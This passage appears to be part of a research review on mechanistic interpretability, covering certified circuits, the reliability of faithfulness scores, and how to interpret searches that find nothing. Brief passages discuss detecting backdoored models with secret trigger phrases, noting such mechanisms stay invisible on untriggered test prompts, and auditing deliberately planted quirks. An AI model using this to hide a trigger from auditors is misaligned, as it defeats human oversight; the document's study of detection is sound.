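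1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability *p* and run the search on the rest. Do this 1,000 times.
2. Certify a component as "in" if a statistical test shows that its probability of selection exceeds a threshold τ, and as "out" if its probability of rejection does.
3. Abstain on every other component, and leave it out of the circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions then hold for any dataset that differs by at most *r* insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

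*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

Changing *r* examples can affect a run only if at least one of them escapes deletion, which has probability 1 − *p*^*r*, so a component's probability of selection can change by at most that much. The formula keeps this change below τ − 0.5, so a component selected with probability above τ stays above one half. Strictly, this proves only that the majority vote would not flip. A component could still fall below τ on the new dataset and drop out of the circuit, so the guarantee for the whole circuit is weaker than Anani and colleagues state.

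The experiments on image classifiers used *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives *r* = 1, a change to one of 50 images. For GPT-2 Small, *r* ranged from 8 to 59. The largest values came from deleting 99% of the prompts each time. With 100 prompts, that leaves one on average, so these circuits consist of edges that the search selects almost regardless of which prompt it is run on.

Leaving out unstable components made the circuits smaller. On the indirect object task, the certified circuit needed 58% fewer edges than the ordinary EAP-IG circuit for the same accuracy. The extra computing time was modest, at least for the image classifier, where storing intermediate results let 1,000 runs take only 2.4 times as long as one. But leaving out unstable components can also remove parts of the mechanism, because a certified circuit, like a strict core, can lose both inputs to an OR gate.

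A stable circuit may also behave unlike the model. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 87% of the images. Anani and colleagues build a separate circuit for each class and test it only on images of that class, so a circuit scores higher if it favours that class. They present the higher accuracy as an advantage, but it is an error in a circuit meant to explain the model. They do warn that readers could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account.

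### What a search that stops early has shown

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that finding small circuits is hard even in multilayer perceptrons. Deciding whether any circuit of at most a given size reproduces the model's output on one input is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed circuit quickly, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. If the circuit has to work on all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a harder class still, because checking a single proposal then means ruling out every possible counterexample. Similarly, Simas proves that confirming a system can do without even one of its inputs is coNP-complete when the system is given as a compact program rather than a full table.

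Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard, since Adolfi and colleagues show that these problems are hard to approximate. Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find, and a binary search needs only about 15 checks for the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 Small. But most of such a circuit may be superfluous, as the XOR example shows.

A fast search that ends with 500 edges therefore shows that those 500 pass its test, but it doesn't rule out a circuit of 50 edges that would also pass. These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier than the worst case, but a researcher who relies on that needs evidence for it.

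Searches that use a verifier lose less when they stop early. The verifier certifies each removal, so the current circuit is always valid, and its size is an upper limit on the size of the smallest valid circuit. The blocking sets found so far give a lower limit. If a search stops with a circuit of 16 neurons and its blocking sets require at least 12, the smallest valid circuit has between 12 and 16. When a query times out, the search can keep the component, which may leave the circuit larger than necessary but still valid.

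### Scale, regions and understanding

The most obvious objection is that proofs are hard to scale to large models. The largest network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* had 72 candidate filters, and Gross and colleagues' transformers had one attention head. Current verifiers can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain difficult. Certified Circuits works on larger models because it doesn't analyse the network's computation, but this also means it can't certify that a circuit matches the model.

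Even with faster verifiers, the search's specification would still have to include a choice of which inputs a proof should cover, and the proof can't justify that choice. For images, small changes to pixels define a natural region of inputs. Text has no obvious equivalent, because a slight shift in a word's internal representation is not a paraphrase. If the region is too narrow, the certificate is easy to obtain, and if it is too wide, the circuit has to handle inputs that will never occur.

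A certified circuit is also only a list of parts. One certified circuit, for a picture of a bird, contained a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. The researchers found that the filter responded strongly to the part of the image where the alterations were concentrated, and suggested that it might stabilise the circuit there. The certificate does not support this interpretation. Compact proofs come closer to certifying an explanation, but so far only for very simple models.

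Many claims don't need a proof. If a circuit agrees with the model on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than about 0.1% of prompts of that kind. That is enough to describe typical behaviour, but not when someone may be looking for the exceptions, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random.

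## Does a higher faithfulness score mean a better account of the mechanism?

Few researchers can prove anything about the circuits they find, so most choose between candidates by faithfulness score. This makes sense only if the circuit with the higher score is usually the better account of the mechanism. People who report graded scores tend to assume that it is, but the other three views give reasons to doubt it. The dispute began with *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which showed how much the score of an unchanged circuit can vary when the test changes.

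### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test in terms of six choices. The last column of the table lists the choices used to compute the published score of the indirect object circuit.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLP blocks, neurons, features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
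| Replacement value | Zero, an average, another prompt's value, random noise | An average |
| Token positions | All, or only specified ones | Specified ones |
| Direction | Remove signals from a clean run, or restore them in a corrupted run | Remove |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | The complement |

Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

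Wang and colleagues' test gave their circuit a faithfulness score of 87%. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the test. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Ablating at every token position lowered it, as did resampling instead of averaging, although the effect of resampling was not statistically significant for edges. Some variants scored above 100% and others below 0%. The variant that matched Wang and colleagues' own description of the circuit, ablating edges at specified positions, gave a median score well over 100%. On more than half of the prompts, then, the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

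Even minor details affected the score, which rose steadily with the number of reference prompts used to compute the averages and was higher for sentences where the repeated name comes first.

A circuit from another model, Pythia-2.8B, shows how a replacement value can do more than remove information. The circuit helps the model recall which of three sports an athlete plays, so guessing would be right a third of the time. With resampling, the circuit was never right. The replacement signals came from prompts about athletes in other sports, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer. With averages, it did dramatically better. (The researchers who published this circuit were looking for the place where recall happens and had not claimed to have the whole mechanism.)

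### Averaging over prompts

The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose a circuit has these logit differences on two prompts.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 900% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.05 | 490% |

Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's gives 100%, while averaging the two percentages gives 490%. Neither figure shows that the circuit is wrong by 0.8 on both prompts, because the two errors cancel in the first and the second depends almost entirely on a prompt where the model barely had a preference. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score for the same circuit.

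Scores on single prompts also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and ask researchers to report worst cases as well as averages.

Small denominators explain most of the outliers. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, ran a separate search for every prompt, so each circuit had to fit only one prompt, and the scores still varied greatly. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an error equal to 27% of the model's behaviour, and a larger circuit had an error about 80 times that behaviour. The worst relative errors came from prompts like the second one in the table, where the model had almost no preference and the denominator was therefore small.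 The absolute errors on those prompts tended to be smaller than elsewhere, so Wu and colleagues consider this kind of variation largely harmless.

Some of the spread could still be a problem. Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Small uses different edges for different sentence templates. When the model had to match a verb to its subject, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. A circuit built by averaging over all templates might therefore work for one group and fail on the other.

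### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues argue that the same circuit gets such different scores because each kind of ablation requires the circuit to do a different task. Their clearest example is one of the tiny compiled transformers on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, which computes the proportion of tokens so far that are x's. One edge, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries each token's position to the head. Positions are the same in every sequence, so resampling preserves that information and the circuit works without the edge, whereas zero ablation removes the information and the circuit needs the edge.

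Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit but had searched with resampling, under which the edge isn't needed. Miller and colleagues instead compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires, and found that ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly. The apparent failure had come from using one ablation for the search and another to define the correct circuit.

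In the indirect object task, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name, while mean ablation suits one who wants only the components that choose between the names. Two tests that give different scores may both be right, because they require the circuit to do different things.

This explanation doesn't cover everything Miller and colleagues found. Computing an average from more reference prompts, or dividing before averaging, hardly changes the task, but either one changes the score. Someone who trusts the scores could still reasonably reply that circuits should be compared only under one fixed specification.

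### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether scores rank circuits correctly under the same specification. They used four tasks with published circuits in trained language models, including the indirect object and greater-than tasks, and ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to contain known mechanisms. They compared only circuits of equal size.

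They measured each circuit in two ways. Its faithfulness *s* is the negative of the KL divergence between its output and the model's on 100 prompts, so higher is better. Its behavioural quality *Q* is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the model's, with the complement always resampled. (For the greater-than task, *Q* is the share of answers that give a later year.) If *B* is the circuit with the higher *Q* and *W* the one with the lower, the score misranks the pair when

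*Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*) but *s*(*W*) > *s*(*B*).

The first experiment involved no search. Geng and colleagues made variants of each reference circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to three-quarters of them with components from outside the circuit. With resampling, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of variants in the four language-model tasks. On the greater-than task, the figure rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, which is no better than chance. The circuits and their *Q* values were the same, and only the ablation used to compute *s* had changed. But zeros did better than averages when the researchers compared the published indirect object circuit with its variants. The score misranked 3.9% of those pairs with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

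The second experiment used circuits from four search methods, each run 30 times per task. The fourth method, Edge-SP, learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. The table shows how often the score misranked two circuits from the same method on the language-model tasks.

| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
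| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

One circuit may score higher on faithfulness than another and still be a worse guide to what the model normally does. Geng and colleagues attribute this to what they call context distortion. Ablating the components outside a circuit changes the inputs to those inside it, so the circuit runs under conditions that don't occur in the intact model. A circuit may then score higher because it works better with the replacement signals.

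To test this, they picked 100 pairs that the score misranked on both sets of prompts and whose *Q* differed by at least half a percentage point. They then put some of the intact model's signals back into the complement, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection reversed the order on both sets of prompts. They had divided the signals into groups, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups was enough.

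### What counts as the better circuit

These results depend on *Q*, which is itself a measure of behaviour under ablation. Geng and colleagues concede that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. They defend *Q* by showing that it is near 100% for the known mechanisms in InterpBench and generally falls as they replace more of a circuit. For the indirect object circuit, *Q* drops from 99% to an average of 48% when they replace three-quarters of the edges.

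That supports using *Q* to tell a good circuit from a bad one, but it gives less support for using *Q* to choose between two good ones. In nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average *Q* than the reference circuit, which is supposed to contain the real mechanism. Those references keep every outgoing connection of each known component, including some that the mechanism may not need, so the EAP-IG circuits could still contain all the working parts. Even so, a higher *Q* in this range can't show which circuit is closer to the mechanism.

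Miller and colleagues would also predict the high rates with zeros and averages. If zero ablation sets a different task from resampling, we would expect a score based on zeros to disagree with answers obtained by resampling. The disagreement shows that one test can't replace the other, but not that the test with zeros is at fault.

That objection doesn't apply to the rates for resampling, but most of those errors are small. Among the circuits that the search methods returned, the median difference in *Q* within a misranked pair was 0.67 percentage points. On tasks with one answer per prompt, *Q* is based on 300 answers (100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement signals), so this is a difference of two answers. A different sample of prompts could easily have reversed the order of many of these pairs. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more, which is less than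 1% of all the pairs compared. Large errors were more common among the hand-edited variants, at 333 out of 2,879.

Changing the metric doesn't solve the problem either. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between search results, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all gave the higher score to the circuit with the lower *Q*.

Geng and colleagues ran no matched controls for the restoration experiment, and the same procedure might reverse correctly ranked pairs just as often. With fifty attempts per pair, even a 10% chance of reversal on each attempt would produce at least one reversal 99% of the time. The reversals did carry over to new prompts, which suggests that they weren't random noise. Until someone runs the controls, though, the experiment shows that rankings are sensitive to the signals around a circuit, but not that restoring the signals corrects them.

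With resampling, a large difference in score between circuits of equal size is decent evidence about which one better reproduces the model's answers, but a small difference is poor evidence even of that.

### Rewarding a search for the score

If researchers can be misled by a score, a search that learns to maximise it might be misled more thoroughly. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a policy by reinforcement learning to prune GPT-2 Small. For each behaviour, EAP-IG first selects 3,000 candidate edges. The policy removes edges in batches until it decides to stop, and each step earns the resulting change in

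Φ = (1 − *k*/3000) − 5 · max(0, τ − *f*).

Here *k* is the number of edges left, *f* is the circuit's faithfulness, based on KL divergence, and the target τ is the faithfulness of all 3,000 candidates together. Removing 300 edges adds 0.1 to Φ, and falling 0.02 short of the target subtracts 0.1. The policy can therefore raise Φ by pruning edges until faithfulness starts to fall, and the formula has no term for the mechanism.

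After training on twelve variants of three tasks, the policy found circuits for seven behaviours it had never seen. But reaching the faithfulness target meant little, because almost any large enough subset of the candidates could reach it. A policy trained from scratch on each new behaviour also reached it quickly, with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large. Other methods found much smaller circuits. For completing acronyms, EAP-IG needed 100 edges for a faithfulness of 0.91 and ACDC needed 103 for 0.94, while the learned policy, after some extra training, used 445 for 0.96. Ranking these by score alone would favour the learned policy's circuit, which is over four times as large as ACDC's and scores only 0.02 higher. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tries to correct for this with a summary score that gives extra weight to performance at small circuit sizes.

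Khadka recognised that a circuit could earn a high reward without being the real mechanism, and checked for this in three ways.

- Recovery: does the circuit contain the components that people had already identified by hand? It contained all seven for predicting gendered pronouns and 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement.
- Necessity: does the behaviour collapse when the circuit is ablated? Faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04.
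- Specificity: does a random circuit of the same size fail? Its faithfulness was 0.00 for all seven behaviours.

Only the recovery check uses evidence from outside the search, but these circuits are large enough to pass it fairly easily. The pronoun circuit had 628 edges in a graph of 158 nodes, so it would touch many of the right heads even if the policy had chosen badly. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those heads a random selection from the same 3,000 candidates would include. The necessity check, like any complement test, passes if the circuit contains even one indispensable step.

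Khadka reports no case of the policy exploiting the reward, and the checks give some reason to think that the circuits contain real parts of the mechanism, but they can't show that every edge is part of it. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in each circuit were ones that a simple ranking by EAP-IG score would have dropped, and deleting them lowered faithfulness for nine of ten behaviours. Khadka takes this as a sign that the policy keeps important edges that the ranking scores too low. But an edge that only compensates for distortion from ablation would also raise faithfulness, so the policy would be rewarded for keeping it too.

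### Evidence that would decide the question

The most direct test would use networks with known mechanisms and rank circuits of equal size by how much of the mechanism they contain, instead of by their answers. If higher scores went with larger shares of the mechanism, even among circuits that all score well, that would justify using the scores. Geng and colleagues' edited circuits come close to meeting this requirement, because each keeps a known fraction of its reference. The references would have to include only connections that the mechanism needs under the ablation used for the score. Otherwise, the test would repeat the mistake that Miller and colleagues found in the compiled transformers.

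A good result on models with known mechanisms might not carry over to ordinary language models, which have more redundancy and whose mechanisms are unknown. For ordinary models, researchers could test which of two circuits better predicts the effect of a new intervention on the intact model, such as changing the output of one attention head. The rest of the model would keep working normally, which would greatly reduce context distortion. If the circuit with the higher faithfulness score usually made better predictions, researchers could trust the score beyond the test that produced it.

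### What to report about a partial circuit

In the meantime, a researcher with a partial circuit can report enough for others to judge how much to rely on its faithfulness score. Five details are the most important to report.

- The specification. This covers Miller and colleagues' six choices, the metric, the prompts and the order of averaging and dividing. It can also limit what to call the result. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) studies how a model refuses harmful requests, and its corrupted run is the same request with one internal direction removed. The paper calls what it finds a "reconstruction circuit", because the circuit restores that direction and may not be how the model normally produces it from a prompt.
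- The spread across prompts. An average should come with the range of the middle half, the worst cases and separate figures for each template. Scores above 100% or below zero should stay as they are, since cutting them off hides errors. Where the model has almost no preference, the absolute gap in logits is more informative than a percentage.
- A control of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all of its rivals. That is a low bar, because random edges rarely connect into anything useful. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) matches its random controls by layer as well as size. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gives the random circuits an advantage in size. Its indirect object circuit, with 0.4% of the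 model's nodes, was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits with up to about 60% of them.
- A complement test. The names vary: *Slaying the Hydra* calls the effect of removing the circuit "kill", while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls a similar measure "completeness" and gives a perfect circuit a zero. A report should therefore say what was removed and what was left. It should also say how little is enough to cause the collapse. In GPT-2, Punzo and colleagues deleted only the top 20 edges of their animacy circuit, and a new search of the remaining graph found nothing more than 2.4% faithful.
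- The unexplained remainder. A report should give its size on the stated metric, the prompts where it is largest, and whether the search finished or ran out of budget.

In Khadka's comparison, ACDC found a partial circuit of this kind for prompts like "The capital of France is". Its best circuit across three thresholds had 113 edges and a faithfulness of 0.72. This supports the claim that, with corrupted signals on every other edge, those 113 edges remove 72% of the KL divergence that cutting every edge would cause. The score doesn't mean that 28% of the mechanism is missing. The learned policy reached 0.89 on the same behaviour with 650 edges, so a larger circuit can account for at least some of what ACDC left unexplained.

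## What follows when the search finds nothing?

When a search finds nothing, the researcher can examine only the search itself, because there is no partial circuit to test further. The conclusion depends first on which of two questions the researcher was asking.

### Two kinds of empty result

When a model certainly has a behaviour, some mechanism must produce it, even if every search for that mechanism returns nothing. GPT-2 Small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of indirect object sentences, although more than half of Mahale's specifications returned no circuit. However many searches fail, they show at most that the behaviour has no compact mechanism built from the parts and connections that the searches could have returned. The computation might be spread over more edges than the size limit allows, or it might run along directions that cut across the heads and MLP blocks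 in the graph.

An empty search justifies calling the behaviour "distributed" only if the search would probably have found a compact circuit had there been one.

Other searches test whether a model has a particular mechanism at all. A researcher might want to know whether a model has a second circuit for animacy, or whether someone has trained it to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger phrase. In these cases the mechanism may not exist, and a search that finds nothing can be evidence that it doesn't.

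If a model does the indirect object task but a search finds no name mover heads, the result is evidence that the model lacks them. It also makes every other possible mechanism more likely, since the model must do the task somehow.

### How much an empty search lowers the probability

If finding a circuit would make it more probable that the mechanism exists, then failing to find one must make it less probable, by an amount that depends on the search. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the common slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true, and should mean only that absence of evidence is usually weak evidence of absence.

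Let *p* be the probability that the mechanism exists, as judged before the search, and *s* the sensitivity of the search. Let *f* be its false-positive rate, the probability that it returns something when there is no such mechanism. After an empty search, the probability that the mechanism exists is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.1. With a sensitivity of 0.6, an empty search leaves the mechanism with a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.45), or 0.31. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the probability is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.45), or 0.05. The table also covers a less sensitive search and a researcher who was nearly sure of the mechanism beforehand.

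| Sensitivity | Probability after an empty search, starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The search in the first row is equally likely to return something whether or not the mechanism is present, so an empty result doesn't change the probability that it is present. The two columns show why a report should give the sensitivity and false-positive rate instead of a final probability, since readers who start from different probabilities can then work out their own.

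*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a real example of the first row from medicine. A trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800 patients, but it had only 100. If the treatments had differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result. A test at the usual 5% level has about the same chance when there is no difference at all, so finding no significant difference was almost no evidence against a difference of that size. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

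### Measuring sensitivity with planted mechanisms

Researchers have to measure a circuit search's sensitivity with positive controls, by running the same pipeline on networks that contain a known mechanism of the kind they are looking for. Nobody has a formula for this sensitivity like the one medical researchers use to calculate a trial's power from the number of patients.

A pipeline that recovers 20 of 20 planted mechanisms might still have a sensitivity well below 1. A search with sensitivity *s* finds all twenty with probability *s*²⁰, which is 5% when *s* is 0.86, so we can be 95% confident that the sensitivity is at least 0.86. The "rule of three" in *Missing data as data* gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. If something never happens in *n* trials, its true rate could be up to about 3/*n*, so the pipeline could be missing 15% of such mechanisms. At a sensitivity of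 0.86, an empty search in the earlier example leaves a probability of 0.13 that a mechanism is present. To show a sensitivity of 0.95 with the same confidence, the pipeline would have to recover 59 out of 59.

The bound holds only for mechanisms like those planted. Planted mechanisms often come from short programs or very small networks with little redundancy, which makes them easier to find. If the pipeline finds natural mechanisms half as often, its sensitivity is 0.43 and the remaining probability is 0.39. A better control therefore includes strong and weak mechanisms, some compact and some spread out, in networks as similar as possible to the one under study. Such a control can show where detection starts to fail. The specification also has to stay the same, because changing the metric alone can determine whether a search finds anything.

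### Repeated runs with the same blind spot

Running an insensitive search several times would be an easy way to improve it if each run missed different things. Three independent searches, each with a sensitivity of 0.6, would all miss a real mechanism only 6.4% of the time. If all three found nothing, the probability that a mechanism exists would fall from 0.5 to 0.08.

Runs of the same pipeline are rarely independent in this way. Suppose that 30% of the possible mechanisms lie outside what the pipeline searches, and that each run finds any of the others six times out of seven. A single run still has a sensitivity of 0.6. But three empty runs now lower the probability only to 0.29, compared with 0.31 after the first, because no run could find three-quarters of the mechanisms that the first run missed. A different graph or a different kind of ablation would be more useful than another random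 seed. The same applies to research agents if every run of an agent stops searching at the same early point.

Counting empty results can mislead even when the studies are independent. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Nineteen found no significant benefit, yet the combined data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Researchers who repeat a search should therefore combine the measured effects instead of only counting how many results were significant.

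### Ruling out effects large enough to matter

Many null results come from a statistical test, such as a test of whether ablating a suspected backup head changes accuracy. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that an ordinary *p*-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never evidence for it. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, no procedure can show that an effect is exactly zero without measuring every possible case. A researcher can, however, rule out effects large enough to matter.

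*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard method. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, preferably before seeing the data. That effect size, taken in each direction, sets two limits. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one against effects at or beyond each limit. If both tests reject those effects, the researcher can treat the true effect as negligible. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

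Suppose a change of 2 percentage points in accuracy would matter, and ablating the suspected backup lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. If the 90% interval for the drop runs from −0.5 to 1.1, any effect is too small to matter, but if it runs from −3.0 to 3.6, the experiment is inconclusive. Both results would be "not significant" in an ordinary test, and a reader who saw only that phrase couldn't tell them apart.

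Choosing the limit is the hard part, and averaging over prompts makes it harder. A mechanism that changes average accuracy by 2 points might have a slight effect on every prompt, or it might determine the answer on 2% of them. A mechanism that responds to a secret trigger would have no effect on test prompts without the trigger, however many the researcher used. The limit should therefore apply to the researcher's best guess at the prompts on which the mechanism would act.

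### Do models copy rare and common words differently?

Bayat Makou and colleagues reported their null result on copying in enough detail for readers to judge its sensitivity. Each of their prompts contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, so the correct next word was the target. They drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture of the four. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

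The circuits' edges did depend on word frequency. Two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index, a statistically reliable difference in every model. Someone who compared only the edges could have claimed to have found a special circuit for rare words.

The transfer tests, however, suggested that the edges found in only one condition were not specialized for it. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy. Edges specialized for rare words should have helped much less with common ones. On average, the added edges helped in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own, depending on the model. The researchers also replaced the internal state at the end of one prompt with the state from the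 end of a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

For the positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Seven learned both rules, and six of those used different components for each. The pipeline detected the difference in all six, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. But six successes out of six show only that the sensitivity is above 0.61, with 95% confidence. The planted difference was also large, since copying relied on attention heads and the memorised table on MLP blocks. The researchers acknowledge that their pipeline might still miss competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a language model.

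The transfer tests did find a difference, but it was near the limit of what they could reliably detect. Edges specific to one condition helped more in that condition by 0.016 to 0.029, and the advantage was significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling, because it disappeared with zero ablation and was not significant with mean ablation.

Neither result is conclusive. With zeros, the three largest models could barely do the task, and the added edges raised accuracy by at most 0.004, which left almost no room for an advantage to appear. In Pythia-160M, where the edges still helped, the advantage did vanish. With averages, the advantage in the three largest models was between 0.048 and 0.069, two to four times as large as with resampling. It was not statistically significant, presumably because the measurements varied more. Counting this as a disappearance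 is the mistake that Altman and Bland warned about.

The researchers make a similar point about their second task, subject-verb agreement. One of the five models showed a significant advantage of 0.019 there with resampling but not with the other ablations, and the researchers say this doesn't prove that the ablations disagree. The copying results are therefore good evidence against a wholly separate circuit for rare words, but they leave a small difference unexplained.

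In all 75 circuits, ACDC also kept or removed each edge at every token position together, so it couldn't detect whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. A separate check suggested that the bands do differ very slightly in this way. The models also settle on their answer in later layers when the words are rare, but this difference in timing is compatible with using the same components.

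Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits would have made such differences harder to see. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. In the largest model, the edges shared by all five conditions gave about 12% accuracy when only the selected edges were kept, and 85 percentage points more when tested the common way. If the unselected connections can do the task by themselves, a circuit will succeed on every band whatever edges it contains, so a transfer test can't show much.

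### One diffuse candidate and one that worked the wrong way

When a candidate returned by a search fails a test, the failure counts against that candidate but provides little evidence about mechanisms the search never proposed. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) shows that such failures can take very different forms.

Xu looked for groups of attention heads that tend to focus sharply on the same inputs, without specifying what the heads should do. Xu then ran what the paper calls a closure test, ablating each group and comparing the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same number of heads. Four groups from two language models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, passed, one of them only weakly.

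That group had 25 heads spread over seven layers of Pythia 1B. The prompts were artificial sequences with a repeated pattern to continue. Removing the group raised the model's loss by 2.69, compared with an average of 1.47 for random sets from the same layers and 3.75 for all 56 heads in those layers. The group mattered more than its size suggests, but Xu concludes that it was too diffuse to call a circuit. The comparison is also weak because it used only five random sets, and an ordinary group would have a one in six chance of doing more damage than all five.

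Before any ablation, the model's loss on these prompts was 9.92, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 20,000. There may have been hardly any behaviour for a circuit to explain, even though the result looks like what a search would find if the mechanism were too spread out to isolate. A researcher should check that the model can do the task before interpreting a failure to find the mechanism.

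The other negative result came from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of the 64 subnetworks, or experts, in each layer. On natural text, the clustering at first found nothing that matched the known types of head. Xu then sorted the 2,000 inputs into four groups by which experts they used, and one group of 637 showed clear structure. None of ten random groupings showed structure as clear, so the pattern was unlikely to have come from simply dividing the inputs into groups.

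The best candidate from this group had 22 heads, and removing them improved the model's predictions. Loss fell by 0.65 on the inputs where Xu had found the heads and by 1.25 on the rest, while removing random heads lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. The effect was too large for low statistical power to explain. Xu describes the heads as mostly adding noise and counts the candidate as a failure.

The other measures complicate this conclusion. On the 637 inputs, accuracy hardly changed and the logit of the right token fell by 1.52, which is damage by Xu's own criteria. Loss can still improve if the logits of wrong tokens fall further. Heads that harm the right answer can also have a function, as the negative name movers do in the indirect object circuit. The result is evidence that these 22 heads don't help OLMoE predict the next word, but weaker evidence that they have no organised role.

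Xu also describes a case where a search would have missed heads that mattered. Some heads in the fully trained OLMo 1B attend strongly to the first token of the text. Early in training, the same heads did not favor that token, so a search for this attention pattern would have found nothing. But ablating them already reduced accuracy far more than ablating random heads.

### Three tools that gave no uplift

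Some tools translate a model's activations into words or named features instead of searching for a circuit. If such a tool is insensitive, its failure to report a cause is little evidence that the cause is absent. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether three of these tools help to explain why a model behaved as it did. All four researchers had helped to develop one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

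In the CHIVE pipeline, an agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

These experiments supplied questions with known answers. A second agent read the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of the tools up to five times:

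- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, with a written description of each feature.

None of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with two target models and with agents from three companies. They also tried different settings and had another model improve the prompts overnight. The agents used the tools' output, but misleading readings offset the helpful ones. The output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

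The study has a partial positive control, because the same kinds of tools had helped auditors find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the traces that such training leaves. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, whereas a natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, so nothing stands out. Success with planted quirks was therefore a poor guide to how well the tools would detect natural causes.

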